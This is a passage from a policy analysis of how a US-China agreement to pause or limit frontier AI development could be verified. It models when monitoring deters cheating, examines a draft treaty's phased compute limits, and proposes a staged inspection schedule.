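The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the project in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the racing payoff. With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating does not pay if:

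2.5 ≥ (p × 1.0) + ((1 − p) × 3.2)

This requires p to be at least 32%. If discoveries arrive at random at a rate of m per month, and the rival has w months to respond, the condition becomes:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Halving the time to respond therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept m above 0.0556. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when the time to respond, w, falls to 6.89 months.

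| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Discoveries needed per month | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

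The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A country needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
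| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The model's range ends at 31.8 months, because by then the 36-month pause would expire before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the assumed time between AI automating engineering and AI surpassing scientists only moves the date from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and monitoring cost and had no data to estimate them. The model fixes the follower's time to respond to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, and it assumes that every discovery is true and public. It also assumes that the follower overtaking the frozen leader would be decisive. In the example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to surpass human scientists, so this last assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

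The date is sensitive to the assumed risks of catastrophe. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the scenario behind the model, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, restarting the race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let the other cheat, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible.

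The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the date. The time to respond shrinks in every variation that gives a country any time to respond, and it shrinks faster between closely matched countries. Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in chips, which would favour the longer estimates, but he said so while defending his government's export limits. The model also omits the harm of exposing secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider central, so a real pause could fail even where monitoring was cheap.

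If a pause begins before its verification is ready, the important assumption is that monitoring works from the first day. Without working monitoring, each country in the model does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If engineers started work when the pause began, they would have about a 39% chance of finishing the secure processor by month 18.9 and less than a 1% chance of finishing new secure chips.

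Satellites, intelligence agencies and simple chip counts could supply some of the monitoring sooner. In the model, a chance of only 32% of discovering a secret project within a year is enough at the start of the pause, and these methods might achieve that against a large data centre. The required rate of discovery then rises by about 40% in the first year, so the early methods would have to improve while engineers were still building their replacements.

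## What negotiators can do when verification will not be ready

If the United States and China signed an AI agreement after about a year of talks, most of the new equipment needed to verify it would probably not exist yet. Negotiators can start the technical work earlier, accept cruder checks at first, settle the procedures later, apply the treaty before ratification, agree to more modest limits, or wait until verification is ready. They can combine most of these options.

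### Starting before the talks

A two-year head start would probably be enough for the secure processor, even with hurried talks. Several groups called for this kind of preparation in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about AI systems that research how to build better ones. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this development, but did not specify which tools.

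The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, so "pacing" could end up meaning pausing. With better verification, they could restrict only the most dangerous activities. But by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification.

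IFP proposes a consortium of AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set goals, pay research teams and lend them hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre to test whether the separate devices work together at an acceptable cost.

IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to discuss which verification technologies each would use, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop common methods and include China in that work. A purely bilateral scheme would miss the large amount of computing power that American and Chinese developers use in other countries. Discussing verification technologies would not commit either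 government to a limit. The scientists who prepared for the nuclear test ban worked on the same basis through years of diplomatic deadlock.

IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed probably matters more. The time saved may be lost, however, if China then insists on redesigning the device. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, proposes that researchers test candidate systems jointly before governments settle into treaty positions, in short cycles that allow for revision. He suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. If the United States and China both tried to defeat the same published design, each would learn something without letting the other into its laboratories.

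The main risk of starting early is wasted work, and the warning sign would be a prototype that only its builders have tested. A device built by the United States or China is not close to ready for a treaty if the other country's engineers have never attacked it.

### Beginning with simple inspections

In 2023 Baker recommended that governments first build an incomplete verification system, with legal powers that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. He based this on the history of nuclear verification, in which the strongest regimes developed after weaker ones. International safeguards, for example, covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. A limited system lets officials learn, while the stakes are lower, whether they can tolerate the cost and the foreign visitors.

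Baker considers three obstacles to verifying AI agreements: secrecy, cost, and the lack of laws and precedents. He argues that preparation could reduce each to a level that governments have accepted before. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards inspections, or less, if the rules covered only development that needs very large amounts of computing. He concedes that governments currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they may tolerate less expense and disruption.

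Strong verification regimes had weak predecessors, but this history doesn't show that weak regimes usually become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone 54 years without inspectors. Nuclear safeguards did improve, but only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. A similar near miss with AI might be a catastrophe, so negotiators should include dates for stronger checks and the power to search for undeclared sites in the first agreement.

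A verification system that had stopped improving would be fairly easy to recognise, because inspectors would keep reporting that declared data centres were in order while sales records or intelligence pointed to undeclared chips.

### How one draft agreement phases its checks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, first published in November 2025 by four authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full treaty text. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve smaller runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

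The treaty text gives governments 120 days from entry into force to find these clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. An appendix describes a more gradual schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The last column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would need to complete a banned training run.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Monitoring begins by | Time needed for a banned run |
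|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The authors assume that each chip performs about 990 trillion useful operations per second, so for a cluster of N chips:

days needed = 10²⁴ / (N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The deadlines closely follow the last column. The smallest cluster in each group comes under monitoring at about the time it could finish a banned run, but a larger cluster in the same group could finish well before its deadline. A cluster with 9,900 chips, for example, would need just over a day and could go unmonitored until day 10. The danger is limited because the threshold was deliberately set below the level at which models are expected to be dangerous, given current methods. In a real agreement, negotiators should still base each deadline on the largest cluster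 in the group. They would also have to choose between the appendix's two years for the smallest clusters and the 120 days in the treaty text.

The paper acknowledges that a phased schedule gives a government more time to hide chips. It proposes sending inspectors to the major data centres on the first day to stop chips from leaving, and having intelligence agencies estimate each country's holdings before the agreement takes effect.

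Another appendix describes a hypothetical sequence of steps, with no dates attached, by which the two countries might reach a signed agreement. They would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing, and then put the full agreement into effect. Two further stages cover the safe development of superintelligence.

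### Signing before the procedures are finished

Under the draft, governments would write many of the details later in annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories. This approach comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A technical body would choose the inspection methods and update them, and its director could change some limits immediately for up to 30 days. Governments could then sign before the details were finished and revise the rules as AI changed.

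But technical commissions often fail to finish their work. The chemical weapons treaty's commission left more than 50 matters unresolved, and governments are still drafting the test ban's inspection manual after 30 years. The draft agreement on chips has a good safeguard against this. If the technical body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. A country that delays the procedures therefore loses the use of its own chips.

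The draft's voting rules weaken that safeguard. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own secret data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A council of two would need a different rule, perhaps allowing each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot refuse.

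A time limit on the agreement would put some pressure on the commission. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends restricting AI for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He is concerned with how an agreement should end, but negotiators could also give the organisation the same deadline for finishing the inspection procedures. He warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend the period preparing to race. The plan is failing if the commission's list of open questions stops shrinking, or if a government cites a missing procedure as its reason for turning inspectors away.

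Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratification. This saved about four months for the conventional-forces treaty and two weeks in Syria. It shortens the legal delay but does not speed up the engineering. A state can normally end provisional application just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

Domestic law is a further difficulty, because most American AI data centres are privately owned. A president could probably admit foreign inspectors to a government site more easily than to a company's. If inspections were still limited to government buildings months after signature, provisional application would not be working. It may be easier to start with instruments than with inspectors. Baker notes that states can legally host the test ban's monitoring stations before the treaty is in force, and a willing government could likewise install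 power meters or cameras in its own data centres.

### Limiting less, or waiting

Negotiators can limit a treaty to what they can already check, as they did in 1963 when they left underground explosions out of the nuclear test ban. The ban took effect within months, and the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out most of their nuclear tests underground. For AI, a freeze modelled on Iran's interim deal could halt construction of very large data centres.

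Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which each country must declare very large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. This would make surprises less likely without requiring either country to accept a cap. But a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. The checks would also have to detect secret runs during training, because detection would come too late once someone had copied the finished model.

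A narrow limit also weakens with time. According to a study cited in the draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations two years after signature would achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at signature. IFP thinks the yearly improvement may be at least tenfold, which would make the two-year factor at least 100. The limit no longer works if models trained below it begin to match those it was meant to prevent.

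Negotiators could avoid these half-measures by waiting. Engineers would have time to develop checks that expose fewer secrets, and governments would not commit to a threshold that soon became obsolete.

The draft gives several reasons against it. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as whether they train another, which requires more invasive monitoring. Chips also keep spreading, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres that probably don't exist today.

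Waiting therefore makes sense only if governments pay for the engineering in the meantime and agree on what would make them stop waiting. They could reasonably stop if the share of chips that authorities cannot trace is growing, or if there is evidence that dangerous models no longer require a data centre large enough to detect.

### Objections to designing verification early

Engineers who start before the rules exist may build something that checks the wrong activity. American negotiators needed CargoScan, which looked inside Soviet missile canisters, only because of a late disclosure about one factory, so nobody could have specified it years in advance. Changes in how AI develops may also change what needs checking. Daley points out that models can gain new abilities by doing more computation for each answer, without another training run, and a device that detected only training would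 miss this.

IFP proposes a contest to test verification equipment against mock agreements. Each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and agree to a rule with the others, for example that they may use existing models but not train new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking the rule undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP accepts that no contest could reproduce an attack by a top intelligence service. It also warns that some rules may be impossible to verify, such as one that allows a type of training only when the aim is to make a model safer.

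Negotiators would benefit from knowing that before they wrote such a rule. The objection is still a good reason to delay expensive, specialised equipment, such as a new chip, until the rules are fairly clear. It is a much weaker reason to delay chip registers, tamper-evident enclosures and power meters, which almost any agreement would need.

The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make the cycle worse, because records that seem harmless today may reveal much more to a future AI system.

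Baker replies with examples of secrecy problems that governments have managed. Host countries examined the inspectors' equipment, escorted them everywhere and covered the parts of missiles that inspectors weren't allowed to see. By the IAEA's own account, nobody has ever substantiated a leak of confidential safeguards information. These precautions work well when inspectors visit with tape measures, but they offer less protection when instruments collect data continuously and the data is stored.

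Daley would therefore have designers measure how much each device reveals beyond whether a country is complying, including what a rival could learn by combining many readings with other intelligence. The inspected country would also receive a record of what the device collected and kept. Researchers have demonstrated a way to measure and reduce such leaks for six limited tasks, but not against a hostile state. One reason to begin testing early is that a government can hardly decide how much access to allow before it knows what that access would reveal.

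Even perfect verification equipment cannot make two governments want an agreement. Friedman makes this argument against the AI Futures Project's Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that the access to research that would attract China could make the deal unacceptable in Washington, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. He also reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

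Friedman's essay is an opinion piece in a personal newsletter, but the Trilateral Initiative's unused prototypes support its main point. The project also supports the opposing case for starting early, because it lost political support before the work was finished. Political consent may not outlast a three-year engineering programme, so a government that waits for consent before starting may lose it before the equipment is ready. Friedman himself calls verification research a sensible investment, and he would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

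### A worked schedule

The following schedule is for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It introduces each limit only when the two countries should be able to check it, and states what happens if they can't. The sizes are in H100 equivalents.

| Date | Limits in force | What must be ready | If it is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No new data centres above 10,000 chips; both countries declare existing ones | Intelligence estimates of the other side's sites; agreed definitions and forms; trained inspectors; a written right to visit undeclared sites | Governments postpone signature |
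| Six months | Both declare clusters above 1,000 chips and give notice of very large training runs | Completed chip counts at the largest sites; domestic laws that admit inspectors; a first joint test of the secure processor | Uninspected large sites shut down, which satellites can check from their heat |
| Two years | No training runs above an agreed size | Jointly tested secure processors at the largest sites; a working procedure for disputed results | Inspectors read the code on site, or the chips stay off |

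The six-month date is demanding, since even the much simpler INF inspections took seven months to start. Both governments would need to train inspectors and rehearse at their own data centres before signature. Legislators would also need to see the draft law on access early, or the inspectors could be ready months before they had permission to enter a private building.

Meeting the two-year date depends on when the engineers begin. If the secure processor takes two to three years (again a 90% range), work that starts on the day of signature has a 5% chance of finishing on time. Starting six months earlier raises the chance to about 57%, and a year earlier to 95%. The schedule does not include new secure chips because they would probably arrive too late, but they could replace the added processors later if they proved harder to tamper with.

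This schedule leaves large training runs legal for two years, which would be reckless if governments believed that the next run might be catastrophic. They would then have to ban such runs when they signed the treaty and switch off the largest clusters until inspectors could verify their use. The shutdown would take far more computing out of use, but inspectors could begin confirming that the machines were off as soon as both governments let them in.
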